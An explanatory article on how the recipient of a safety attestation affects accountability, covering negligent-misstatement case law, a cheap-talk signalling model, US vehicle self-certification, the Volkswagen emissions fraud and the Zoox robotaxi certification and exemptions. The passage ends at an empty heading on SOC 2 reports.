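# Who receives a safety certification, and how that affects accountability

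## What a safety attestation is and how its recipient affects liability

A safety attestation is a formal statement by a named party that something meets stated safety criteria. It may cover a car, a factory, a company's computer network or an AI model, and it may go to a government agency, an insurer, a customer, an investor or the public. Companies often make these statements about their own products. The choice of recipient affects how far anyone can hold them accountable, because recipients differ in what they can check and in what they can do if the statement is false. Courts have also long made liability for a careless statement depend on whom its maker meant it for.

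### The basic terms, on a bicycle helmet

Testers check adult bicycle helmets sold in the United States by fixing them to a headform and dropping them onto anvils that represent pavement and curbs. A helmet fails if the headform's peak acceleration exceeds 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration of gravity. Under the rules in *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*, published by the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), every helmet must carry a label certifying that it meets the standard, and the company that certifies the helmet must have a "reasonable testing program".

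The manufacturer can run those tests in its own laboratory, and no official has to approve the helmet before it reaches the shops. The label is therefore a self-certification: an attestation by the party that built the product, with no outside approval needed before sale or use. (For a helmet made abroad the importer certifies. That stretches the term a little, since the importer built nothing, but the importer needs nobody's approval either.)

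The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *CPSIA testing requirements for bicycle helmets* points out that children's products need third-party testing. A third-party audit is an examination by someone outside both the company and its customers, even if the company pays for it. Makers of adult helmets may also hire an outside tester, but they are responsible for compliance either way under the Code of Federal Regulations' *16 C.F.R. Subpart B*.

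Besides the label, the helmet has a written certificate, the General Certificate of Conformity. According to CPSC, the maker must give it to distributors and retailers and produce it for the regulator within 24 hours of a request, but need not give it to consumers. Distributors and retailers are its addressees, the parties to whom the law, a contract or the document's own wording formally directs it. Dealers have the same position for new cars. A relying party is anyone who acts on an attestation, addressee or not, such as a cyclist who buys the helmet because a good shop stocks it. CPSC recently added a requirement to file certificate data electronically through US Customs, so importers' data can reach the agency without a request.

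### What a recipient can do

A recipient may be able to see the evidence behind a claim, test the claim, punish a false one, or withhold something the maker wants. Recipients of the helmet maker's claim differ greatly in these powers. The cyclist sees a label and the retailer sees a certificate, while CPSC can demand the test records, which the maker must keep for at least three years and hand over within 48 hours. CPSC also runs its own tests using the standard's procedures.

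A cyclist could in theory test a helmet, but a proper test takes eight helmets of each size, some of them chilled, heated or soaked beforehand, and a single impact may leave a helmet unable to protect anyone. The cyclist can still choose to buy a different helmet. CPSC can act against a helmet that fails the standard, but it has no approval to withhold because makers don't need one.

Other recipients hold other mixtures. The usual pattern is roughly this, with many exceptions:

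| Recipient | See the evidence | Test the claim | Punish a false claim | Withhold something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Often, on demand | Yes, if it has the staff and equipment | Fines, recalls, court orders | Approval, but only where the law requires approval |
| Insurer | What the applicant supplies | Seldom before a loss, often after one | Refusal to pay, or rescission | Coverage, or a low premium |
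| Customer | What the contract allows | A large buyer sometimes, a small one rarely | A contract claim | The sale |
| Investor | Public filings, and more in a private deal | Rarely | A securities lawsuit | Capital |
| Member of the public | Whatever the company publishes | Rarely | Mostly by way of an agency, a court or the press | Custom and goodwill |

Rescission means cancelling an insurance policy as if it had never existed, because the applicant misstated something important. The penalty is severe, but it comes only after the harm has happened.

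Members of the public look weakest in the table, but a public statement also reaches the other recipients listed there. For example, regulators and customers can both read a company's website.

### Careless statements and the intended reader

*Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (Cardozo, 1931) is the leading American case on who can sue when a certificate is wrong because of carelessness rather than lying. In February 1924, the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet for Fred Stern Co., a rubber importer, that showed a net worth of a little over $1 million. The company was actually insolvent. An employee had entered about $706,000 of fictitious sales in the ledger, and a jury could find that the auditors never looked at the seventeen invoices that supposedly supported them.

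The auditors gave Stern 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet. They knew he would show copies to banks, creditors and others, but not which ones. One copy went to Ultramares, a finance company, which relied on it when lending to Stern and lost money when he went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.32 for the auditors' negligence.

Benjamin Cardozo, chief judge of New York's highest court, agreed that the evidence showed a careless audit but threw out the award. If a slip made auditors liable to everyone who might read their certificate, he wrote, they would face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted an earlier case, *Glanzer v. Shepard*, in which a seller of beans had public weighers certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The buyer overpaid because the weight was wrong, and the weighers had to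 pay back the difference. Informing that buyer was the "end and aim of the transaction", whereas Ultramares was one of many possible readers of the auditors' certificate.

Many American courts have since adopted a somewhat wider rule, from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement is the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, which binds no court until the court adopts it. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information for others' business guidance is liable for financial loss only if two conditions hold:

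- The person who relied on it belongs to a limited group whom the supplier meant to guide, or whom the supplier knew the client meant to guide.
- The loss arose in the transaction that the supplier meant to influence or knew the client meant to influence, or in a substantially similar one.

In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, Lucas (1992) went through the Restatement's illustrations for the California Supreme Court. An auditor who knows that the client wants a $50,000 loan can be liable to the lender, even if the client never names one. An auditor who agrees to a report for one specified bank is not liable to other lenders who obtain it. An auditor who does a routine annual audit for no particular purpose is not liable to lenders or investors either, though everyone knows that they read such audits. Accountants can use this logic when they design reports. A restricted-use report, for example,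 names in advance the only parties meant to use it.

Section 552 has an exception that could matter for safety. The third subsection, which the court quoted in *Badische Corp. v. Caylor*, covers people under a public duty to give information. Their liability extends to the whole class of people the duty is meant to benefit, in any transaction where it is meant to protect them. A certificate required by statute might fall under this exception, but the audit cases do not settle how far it reaches.

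Some courts went further than section 552 and let any reasonably foreseeable reader sue. The New Jersey Supreme Court argued that wider liability would make auditors more thorough, and that they could insure against it and pass on the cost. Wisconsin's high court added that without liability, negligence would go undeterred. Lucas rejected the broader rule in *Bily*. He reasoned that because the client writes the accounts and controls who gets the report, an auditor could face ruinous claims out of proportion to its fault. He also thought that lenders and investors could protect themselves by contract, and doubted that wider liability would improve audits.

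The point about control does not carry over to a manufacturer vouching for its own product. A manufacturer knows its product, runs the tests and decides who gets the certificate, so it is closer to Stern than to Stern's auditors. The worry about unlimited claims still applies, and courts have not confined the underlying rule to accountants. *The Expanding Scope of Providers of Information* (Brown, 2023) reports that federal courts in Pennsylvania have applied that rule to insurance adjusters and real estate brokers.

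English law is stricter about purpose. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman*, decided by the House of Lords in 1990, Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical manufacturer, and then taken it over. Caparo said it had relied on audited accounts showing a pre-tax profit of about £1.3 million, when the true result was a loss of more than £400,000. Caparo was already a shareholder when it made the takeover bid, so it belonged to the group to whom the auditors had reported.

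Caparo lost anyway. The House of Lords held that the maker of a statement was liable only if they knew who would receive it and the particular purpose that person would use it for. The judges said a statutory audit was meant to let shareholders as a body oversee the directors, but Caparo had used the accounts to decide what to buy. Lord Bridge distinguished this from advice to a known person about a known deal, because strangers could use a statement in "more or less general circulation" for purposes its maker had no reason to expect. So an addressee who uses a statement for the wrong purpose may be no better off than a stranger. Fidelity was in a different position because it was the auditors' own client. An archive note from Cambridge Judge Business School (2024) records that Fidelity, by then Caparo's subsidiary, brought its own negligence claim against the auditors.

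These limits apply to purely financial loss. Cardozo noted that a manufacturer can be liable to users it has never dealt with if its carelessness puts a dangerous object into their hands, and Lord Bridge drew a similar line between physical injury and economic loss. An injured cyclist can therefore sue over the helmet itself, whoever received the certificate, but a bank that relied on the certificate when lending to the helmet company has to show that the certificate was for its guidance.

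### Fraud and deceptive statements to the public

Liability for a lie extends to many more people. Cardozo held that Stern's auditors owed a duty of honesty to all the creditors and investors to whom Stern showed the certificate. Fraud, he wrote, includes "the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none". The auditors had certified, as a fact within their own knowledge, that the balance sheet matched the books. If they had never checked, a jury could call that fraud, and he ordered a new trial on that claim. *Bily* likewise kept auditors liable to reasonably foreseeable third parties for intentional fraud. However, Cardozo required that the speaker intended the words to reach the person, or the class of people, who acted on them.

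Legislatures have created further liability for some public statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy a newly registered security sue over a false statement in the registration documents without proving fraud. An accountant who certified the statement can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably. Congress addressed Cardozo's worry about an indeterminate class by defining who can sue and capping damages at the size of the offering.

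For consumer products, the main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Commission can act on a misleading advertisement that wasn't addressed to it, and it doesn't have to prove intent. Private citizens cannot sue under section 5, but many state consumer laws let buyers sue.

Publishing a statement to the world therefore usually adds little to a company's liability for carelessness, but many more people may notice a lie and many more can take action over it.

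### When a public claim is more truthful than a private one

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a wider audience can make a speaker either more or less honest. In its model, a sender knows which of two states the world is in, and two receivers do not. Each receiver chooses one of two actions and wants it to match the true state. The sender's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each receiver. His words are "cheap talk", meaning that nobody can verify them, they bind nobody, and they affect payoffs only by changing what the receivers believe.

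Write v₁ for what the sender gains, in state 1, when the first receiver acts on the truth instead of on a lie, and v₂ for the same gain in state 2. Write w₁ and w₂ for his gains with the second receiver. A negative number is a temptation to lie. An equilibrium in which the sender tells the truth and the receivers believe him exists:

- in private with the first receiver, if v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0;
- in private with the second receiver, if w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0;
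- in public, if v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

A sender who would be honest with each of two receivers in private will also be honest when addressing them together, because neither gives him a reason to lie. But he may be honest in public even if he would lie to each in private. For example, a company always wants bond raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low, so neither has reason to believe what the company tells it privately. When the company has to tell both the same thing, these opposing temptations may cancel out. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In one-sided discipline, the sender would lie to only one receiver in private, and the other's presence keeps him honest. In subversion, a strong temptation to lie to one receiver ruins honest communication with the other. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a letter of recommendation, which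 may be less candid if the writer knows that its subject will read it.

Later work supports the general idea but not every detail. Battaglini and Makarov tested the game in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication between the sender and the first (*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*). McLean gave the sender three possible types instead of two and found cases where the sender can convey information in private but cannot make a credible public statement (*A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, 2008).

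In an invented example of a safety claim, a maker knows that its product has a flaw. If it tells a customer that the product is "compliant", it wins a sale worth 10. A regulator has committed to testing every product whose maker tells it the same thing, and a maker caught lying loses 15. A maker that admits the flaw to the regulator loses 2, and if the customer hears the admission, the maker also loses the sale. Makers of sound products truthfully say "compliant" and pass the test.

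Alone with the customer, the flawed maker lies, because 10 beats nothing. Alone with the regulator it tells the truth, because losing 2 beats losing 15. In public it has to choose one statement for both:

| Value of the sale | Payoff from claiming "compliant" | Payoff from admitting the flaw | What the flawed maker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 − 15 = −5 | −2 | Admits it |
| 13 | 13 − 15 = −2 | −2 | Has no preference |
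| 20 | 20 − 15 = 5 | −2 | Lies |

When a sale is worth 10, the regulator's presence protects the customer, which is called one-sided discipline. When a sale is worth 20, the result is subversion. Every maker says "compliant", whether its product is sound or flawed, so the regulator learns nothing from the claim. A maker with a flawed product would have admitted the flaw to the regulator in private, but now the regulator can find it only by doing the test.

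The example departs from Farrell and Gibbons's model, which assumes that nobody can verify a claim, because here the regulator can. In their model, a message also affects payoffs only by changing what receivers believe, whereas here the word "compliant" itself triggers a test that the regulator has promised. They exclude a similar case from their theory. A company's choice of inventory accounting changes the profits that both the stock market and the tax authority see, but the report is not cheap talk because the tax bill depends directly on the reported figure. The example also assumes a gullible customer. In the model, a customer who knows that makers of flawed products always lie to her in private would ignore the claim and rely on what she already believed about the product.

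The regulator's promise to test claims is the main deterrent to lying in public. If it tests only half of the claims, chosen at random, the expected cost of lying falls from 15 to 7.5, and the break-even sale falls from 13 to 5.5. The maker with a sale of 10 at stake then lies in public as well.

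## Vehicle self-certification in the United States: a certificate addressed to dealers

US vehicle safety law, like the regulator in that example, relies on the threat of a later test. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can check them once they are on sale. The law requires carmakers to address the certificate to the car dealer, rather than to NHTSA or the motorist.

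### What the dealer gets

Section 30112 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits anyone from making a vehicle for sale, selling it, importing it or introducing it into interstate commerce unless it complies with every applicable federal motor vehicle safety standard and is covered by a certificate.

Section 30115 of the U.S. Code requires the manufacturer to certify compliance "to the distributor or dealer at delivery" and to show the certification on a label permanently fixed to the vehicle. Nobody may issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, they would have reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect. A manufacturer can therefore break this rule through carelessness alone.

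The certificate mainly gives the dealer legal protection. Selling a noncompliant car is normally illegal, but section 30112 exempts a dealer who holds the maker's certificate and doesn't know about the problem, without requiring the dealer to test things like the brakes.

Section 30116 adds a financial remedy. If someone discovers the noncompliance after the dealer has bought the car but before a customer has, the maker must do one of two things:

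- Buy the car back at the price the dealer paid, plus transport charges and at least one percent of that price for each month between the notice and the repurchase.
- Supply the parts that would make the car comply, and reimburse the dealer for fitting them.

A dealer who paid $40,000 and waited three months after the notice would get back the $40,000 and the transport charges, plus at least $1,200. If the maker refuses, the dealer can sue in federal court for damages, costs and a reasonable attorney's fee.

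Some certificates depend on documents from other companies. An ambulance builder, for example, may put a body on a chassis from a truck maker. For each standard, the builder must certify either that it followed the truck maker's compliance instructions or that it takes responsibility for compliance.

The car's buyer can read the label but has a weaker position under the statute. Federal courts have generally refused to let private citizens sue under the Safety Act, the 1966 law behind these sections. The Ninth Circuit's 1975 decision in *Handy v. General Motors* is an early example. An injured motorist sues under state product liability law instead, where the certificate is not a complete defense because section 30103(e) of the same title preserves common-law liability even for makers that comply with a federal standard.

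The Supreme Court has made an exception to that protection. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it barred a suit over a 1987 car without a driver's airbag because the Department of Transportation had deliberately let makers choose among several restraint systems. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a suit over a rear seat that had only a lap belt. The regulation also let makers choose a lap belt for that seat, but the Court found that preserving this choice was not an important federal objective. A maker that complies with the standards can therefore still face most injury suits, and the jury may consider evidence that dealers did not see.

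### How NHTSA checks a vehicle it never approved

A maker doesn't file test results with NHTSA before sale. Zoox (2022), an Amazon-owned robotaxi company whose own certificate was later disputed, told the agency in a letter that a maker can base its certificate on physical tests, computer simulation, engineering analysis or technical judgment. The maker doesn't have to use NHTSA's published test procedures.

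Zoox also cited a December 2020 NHTSA interpretation. It allows a maker acting in good faith and with reasonable care to certify a vehicle whose design makes the official test impossible to run, for instance because the procedure requires pressing a pedal that the vehicle lacks. Old procedures therefore don't prevent makers from certifying new designs, but NHTSA may have no ready-made way to check the certificate.

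For ordinary cars, NHTSA buys new vehicles, usually from dealers, and sends them to contract laboratories. Buying at retail stops a maker from supplying a specially prepared car. NHTSA tests only some models against some standards each year, so for most certificates the threat of a test is much weaker than in the earlier example, where a test was certain.

A failure usually leads to a recall, in which the maker notifies owners and fixes the vehicles without charge. A maker must also tell NHTSA within five working days if it decides that its vehicles don't comply, though it can ask the agency to excuse a fault that has no real effect on safety, such as some labeling errors.

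Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after Firestone tires on Ford Explorers failed in a series of fatal crashes. The act led to "early warning" rules that require large makers to send NHTSA regular data on deaths and injuries, property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports. NHTSA can use these data to find faults that no compliance test covers, but it depends on makers to report honestly. In January 2015, Honda agreed to pay $70 million after failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over about eleven years.

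NHTSA had been slow to notice such gaps. In June 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's defects office did not verify that manufacturers' early warning data were complete and accurate. The audit followed General Motors' long delay in recalling cars with faulty ignition switches. It concerned defects rather than compliance certificates, but NHTSA polices both.

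The largest civil penalties have punished what companies told NHTSA, or failed to tell it, after problems appeared. Takata, which made airbag inflators that could explode, agreed in November 2015 to a penalty of up to $200 million, $70 million of it payable in cash. Ford agreed in November 2024 to one of up to $165 million for recalling cars with faulty rearview cameras too slowly and giving incomplete recall information. NHTSA ranked it second only to Takata's at the time. By law, the penalty for a related series of violations has a ceiling, which Congress raised to $105 million in 2015 and which rises with inflation. (Settlements can exceed it by covering more than one series.)

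Misleading the public can cost much more. In 2014 the Justice Department charged Toyota with wire fraud for deceiving consumers about the causes of unintended acceleration, and Toyota paid $1.2 billion to settle the case. Toyota had reassured customers directly in public statements while knowing of problems it had not disclosed. Its certificates to dealers played little part in the case.

### Type approval and the Volkswagen case

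Under the European Union's type-approval system, regulators see the evidence earlier, because a maker must get a national authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. The maker submits technical documents, and a testing body designated by the authority carries out or witnesses the tests. One country's approval is valid throughout the Union. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds, declaring that the vehicle matches the approved type.

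In Europe, the maker still issues its own statement, but only after an outside authority has approved the vehicle type. Of a recipient's four powers, type approval mainly adds the power to withhold approval, and the authority also receives evidence without having to demand it. The system shares weaknesses with auditing, since the maker pays the testing body and can choose which country's authority to approach. European lawmakers responded with a regulation, in effect since September 2020, that requires more checks on cars already on the market and lets the European Commission fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

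Volkswagen's diesel fraud is a good test of what prior approval can prevent, because the company deceived approval authorities in both the US and Europe. Unlike US safety law, US emissions law requires a maker to apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a certificate of conformity before selling a car. The application includes emissions data. Volkswagen obtained these certificates for model years 2009 to 2015.

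The cars contained software that recognized an official test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA estimated in its September 2015 notice of violation that roughly 482,000 2.0-liter cars in the United States were affected. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe, where they had type approval.

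Approval failed to stop the false claim for seven model years. The regulators had the file and official test results, but the car behaved differently outside the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They published the work, commissioned by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, in May 2014.

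Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and began a voluntary recall that December. The California Air Resources Board tested the recalled cars and found that the fix had done little. According to EPA's notice, Volkswagen admitted the truth only when it became clear that the two agencies would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. Although the power to refuse approval had not prevented the fraud, it helped end it. If an agency could only have fined Volkswagen after proving a violation, it would have had less leverage, because the company could have kept selling new cars during the dispute.

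The consequences depended on whom Volkswagen had deceived. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to defraud the United States and its American customers, and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The Federal Trade Commission sued separately over "clean diesel" advertisements in which Volkswagen had made the same false claim to the public. Volkswagen set aside up to about $10 billion to buy back the 2.0-liter cars and compensate their owners.

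This evidence only partly supports prior approval. A regulator that tests cars in the way their makers expect can approve a fraudulent design, and a regulator that buys cars from dealers can miss such a design if it follows a published laboratory procedure. Unannounced tests in realistic conditions would help under either system.

### Zoox certifies a vehicle for itself

The dispute over Zoox's robotaxi was about what the safety standards meant. The robotaxi is driven by software and has no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers sit in two rows facing each other, and the vehicle can drive in either direction. Zoox owns the fleet and runs the ride service itself, so there was no dealer to receive the certificate.

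On June 30, 2022, Zoox certified that the vehicle met all applicable federal standards. In its letter that November, Zoox acknowledged that the vehicle was not for sale and that there was no distributor or dealer "to which Zoox can make such certification". The company had attached a label anyway.

Zoox argued that controlling its fleet was a safety advantage because it could fix any problem quickly and completely. But the usual sale to a dealer also gives another business a reason to care whether the certificate is true. Because Zoox keeps its vehicles, nobody outside the company would have a noncompliant one to return for a refund. Riders buy only a trip and never inspect the vehicle as a purchaser would.

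Other parties relied on the certificate even though nobody was buying the vehicle. California requires autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal standards, so Zoox's claim of compliance mattered for its state permits to test on the road.

To support its certification, Zoox said it had tested prototypes since 2018 and spent eighteen months on physical testing and evaluation after revealing the final design in December 2020. It assessed twenty standards with NHTSA's procedures as written and four with minor adjustments. It devised its own way of applying the controls for three more. It hired many of the test laboratories that NHTSA uses.

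The standards that appear to require equipment for a human driver posed a harder problem. Zoox argued that NHTSA had previously read old rules flexibly when new technology served the same safety purpose. One of its examples was a 1999 letter about hybrid cars. A standard prohibited the engine starter from working while the car was in gear, which would have ruled out hybrids that stop and restart their engines in traffic. NHTSA read the rule as covering only starts by the driver, so the hybrids could comply.

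The precedent helps Zoox less than it might seem, because NHTSA itself had supplied the flexible reading of the hybrid rule, while Zoox relied on its own reading when it certified the robotaxi. Self-certification permits that, since a maker must interpret the standards before it can decide whether it meets them, but the regulator may later disagree.

Zoox openly told NHTSA in the spring of 2022 that it would certify the vehicle, and offered the agency a visit and technical briefings. Publicity material showed that the vehicle had no conventional controls. NHTSA could see the likely problem without taking a measurement, which makes the time it needed to resolve the matter more striking.

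### Three years of inquiry

NHTSA sent Zoox a Special Order, a formal demand for information, on September 6, 2022, and Zoox answered two months later. NHTSA could read Zoox's explanation of how it decided which standards applied, but the public version of the reply is heavily redacted and leaves that explanation out.

The agency opened an investigation on March 3, 2023. The case covered one vehicle at the time, according to the opening summary (NHTSA, 2023), and 64 by the end.

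In 2024 three NHTSA employees inspected a Zoox vehicle at a company facility in Las Vegas, using calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that they found apparent breaches of eight standards. The vehicle had no brake pedal, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers or defoggers. The missing steering wheel was not a breach, because NHTSA had changed the relevant rules in 2022. NHTSA gave Zoox the inspection report in December 2024.

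Most of these findings are weak evidence of danger. A computer that drives using cameras and laser sensors doesn't need a mirror, as Zoox argued. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, likewise said that the findings did not necessarily make the vehicle unsafe and were unrelated to how well its software handled traffic.

The inspectors found that the windshield was not made of the required type of glass, which could endanger people in a crash whoever was driving. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called this "a big screwup" and thought there might be other faults that only crash tests would reveal. His inference is reasonable but unproven. The wrong glass looks more like a failure of the maker's checking than a missing mirror does, because the missing mirror follows from an unusual reading of the rules.

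NHTSA did not publish the inspection report, but it had given copies to the motor vehicle departments of California and Nevada, and the Post obtained the report from them through public records requests. Neither state withdrew permission in response to the report. California noted that the federal review was still open, and Nevada said it had taken no action. Wansley could not see how California could let the testing continue without a federal exemption. Both states could withhold a permit, which NHTSA could not do, but they waited for NHTSA to decide.

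Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, described Zoox's strategy as getting on the road and asking forgiveness later. That description is a little unfair, because Zoox gave the agency advance notice. He has a better case on timing, since Zoox had already completed thousands of trips with employees and guests by March 2025, when the Post's story appeared.

The investigation ended by agreement. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), dated June 5, Zoox still maintained that it had certified the vehicles "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It asked for an exemption anyway, and expected to keep its vehicles on public roads in the meantime and to have the investigation resolved once it received the exemption.

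NHTSA granted the exemption on August 4, 2025, and closed the case the same day. The exemption covered all the vehicles in the inquiry except certain 2023 models, which Zoox had taken off public roads. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary, describes Zoox as an outlier that had certified its vehicles instead of seeking an available exemption. It mentions no penalty and does not resolve whether Zoox had reason to know that its certificate was misleading, which a violation of section 30115 would have required.

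By then, just over three years had passed since Zoox issued the certificate. NHTSA had obtained documents, inspected vehicles and got Zoox to change its approach, but Zoox could run its robotaxis on public roads while the investigation was open. Under an approval requirement, Zoox would have had to wait for approval before running them.

### The terms of the 2025 exemption

The exemption came from a part of the law that lets NHTSA permit noncompliant vehicles for research, demonstrations and similar purposes. The agency had used it for imports, including 347 automated vehicles from 2016 through 2024. In 2025 it extended the program to vehicles built in the United States.

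One of the 28 conditions in NHTSA's (2025) letter to Zoox required the company to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with all federal standards. In their place, Zoox had to use labels or messages inside and outside each vehicle to warn that the vehicle was exempt from some of those standards. It also had to tell members of the public about the exemption before they boarded. The new warning was meant for riders, whereas the 2022 label, which had told riders that the vehicle complied, was a certificate that the law meant for dealers.

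Other conditions gave NHTSA information that self-certification had not provided:

- Zoox had to report crashes and injuries within one business day, and other risky incidents within five. These included traffic citations, unexpected lane departures, and stops of more than two minutes in a travel lane when the vehicle needed outside help.
- It had to report each month on mileage, system failures, lost connections and hard braking, and keep video of the reported events for at least four months.
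- It had to send NHTSA copies of the safety reports it gave to state and local permitting authorities.
- It had to make the vehicles available for inspection on request.

The letter also restricted the service. Zoox could operate only the listed vehicles, in named parts of California and Nevada, and could not keep fares. It could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had submitted a month of data and met with the agency. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever vehicles were operating, and the vehicles had to stay off the road in heavy rain, fog or winds above 25 miles per hour.

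NHTSA could modify, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion, and the permission would expire after a year. The agency could therefore stop the service without proving a defect or a noncompliance. Under self-certification it would have had to order a recall, which the maker can contest.

### Commercial service

Zoox wanted to charge fares, which required a different exemption. It applied for that exemption on August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after getting the first one. It applied under a provision for makers that cannot otherwise sell a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

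This time NHTSA consulted the public before deciding. *Zoox* (2026), the agency's notice of March 11, invited comments for 30 days and directed readers to an online docket. Zoox had submitted nine appendices to support its safety argument and had answered further questions. Because the company claimed confidentiality for parts of this material, the public got redacted versions and so had less evidence than the agency.

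NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption, which runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028. It covers parts of eight standards, on defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, window glass and crash protection. NHTSA will issue Operational Authorizations, which can expand what the vehicles may do as the driving software matures.

Under the approval, Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years but cannot sell any to the public, according to Reuters' report in Claims Journal, *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). Zoox must publish maps of where the vehicles operate, keep its remote operators in the United States, and report crashes and inappropriate stops. It still needs state and local approval to charge fares.

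The three arrangements gave NHTSA very different positions:

| | Certificate, June 2022 | Demonstration exemption, August 2025 | Commercial exemption, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided before use | Zoox | NHTSA | NHTSA, after public comment |
| Main claim | The vehicle meets every applicable standard | The vehicle is suitable for a supervised demonstration | The vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one |
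| Limit on vehicles | None | Listed vehicles only, at first 50 operating at a time | 2,500 a year |
| Fares | No restriction in the certificate | Zoox could not keep them | Allowed, with state and local approval |
| Duration | No end date | One year | Two years |

The claim about overall safety is more useful to a rider than the original certificate, but it is harder to check. A standard for mirrors can specify what a driver must be able to see, whereas overall safety requires a judgment about different kinds of risk. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle. He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system "will operate appropriately", and the adjustable authorizations reflect that doubt.

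Zoox's recalls suggest he had reason to be cautious. NHTSA examined unnecessary hard braking by vehicles with Zoox's driving system and linked it to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Zoox filed a recall in March 2025, although it had finished updating the software the previous November. In December 2025 it recalled vehicles that had crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) shows that Zoox had updated every vehicle on public roads three days before it submitted the report.

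Zoox's argument about controlling its own fleet is strong here, because it could repair every vehicle without waiting for owners to visit a dealer. But for such a company, a recall can mostly serve to tell the regulator and the public about a repair it has already made. Without the duty to file one, outsiders might never learn of the fault.

These recalls concerned how the software drove, which the 2022 certificate hardly covered. Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles again in July 2026, shortly before the commercial exemption, because they might not detect heavy smoke. A vehicle with all the required mirrors and pedals could still have driven into the smoke.

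CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* reports that Zoox has since begun driving in Atlanta. Tesla is now testing whether other makers must also seek an exemption. Bode reported on Techdirt's *nhtsa* page in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's deployment of its Cybercab robotaxi in Austin after the company had declined to seek one. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thought the investigation probably showed that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". A quick decision would strengthen the precedent from Zoox's case, while another three-year inquiry would make self-certification look like the faster way to market.

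### Federal proposals on safety cases

One proposed remedy for the gap in the standards is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A robotaxi company might argue that its vehicle can drive safely in one city in dry weather, and support this with simulations, road tests and an account of what happens when a sensor fails. Unlike a compliance certificate, which covers only subjects that have a standard, a safety case has to address how the vehicle drives.

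In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary program along these lines, the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (ADS stands for automated driving system). Participating companies would need an independent assessment of their safety case and safety management, in effect a third-party audit mainly for the regulator. But the program would not cover a maker that preferred to certify its own vehicle and stay outside.

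The SELF DRIVE Act, as drafted in Congress in early 2026, would go further and require makers of automated vehicles to prepare a safety case. How much accountability this added would depend on who received the document. NHTSA could question the claims in a full version and compare them with incident reports. Riders and outside researchers would need a published version, as the public does with frontier AI developers' safety frameworks. Companies would probably redact some of it, as Zoox did in its exemption application.

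NHTSA has meanwhile concentrated on exemptions and new standards. It plans to simplify applications for commercial exemptions and to let its administrator apply exemptions to vehicles already built, which would help a company that built vehicles before seeking permission.

The agency is also working on rules for how automated vehicles behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. Robotaxis had been passing stopped school buses, entering construction zones and getting in the way of emergency crews. That month, Morrison said NHTSA expected to write its first standards for driving software before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Until then, a maker can certify compliance with every federal standard without certifying that its software drives safely.

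Another proposal could take effect sooner and reduce NHTSA's control over these vehicles. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. The requirement makes little sense for a car that nobody can drive, but Zoox needed an exemption because of the old equipment rules, and that exemption allows NHTSA to cap the fleet, demand extra reports and withdraw permission at will. If the agency removes all the rules that such vehicles break before it has standards for automated driving, manufacturers could truthfully certify the vehicles and put them on the road without seeking permission.

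## SOC 2 reports: security assurance for business customers

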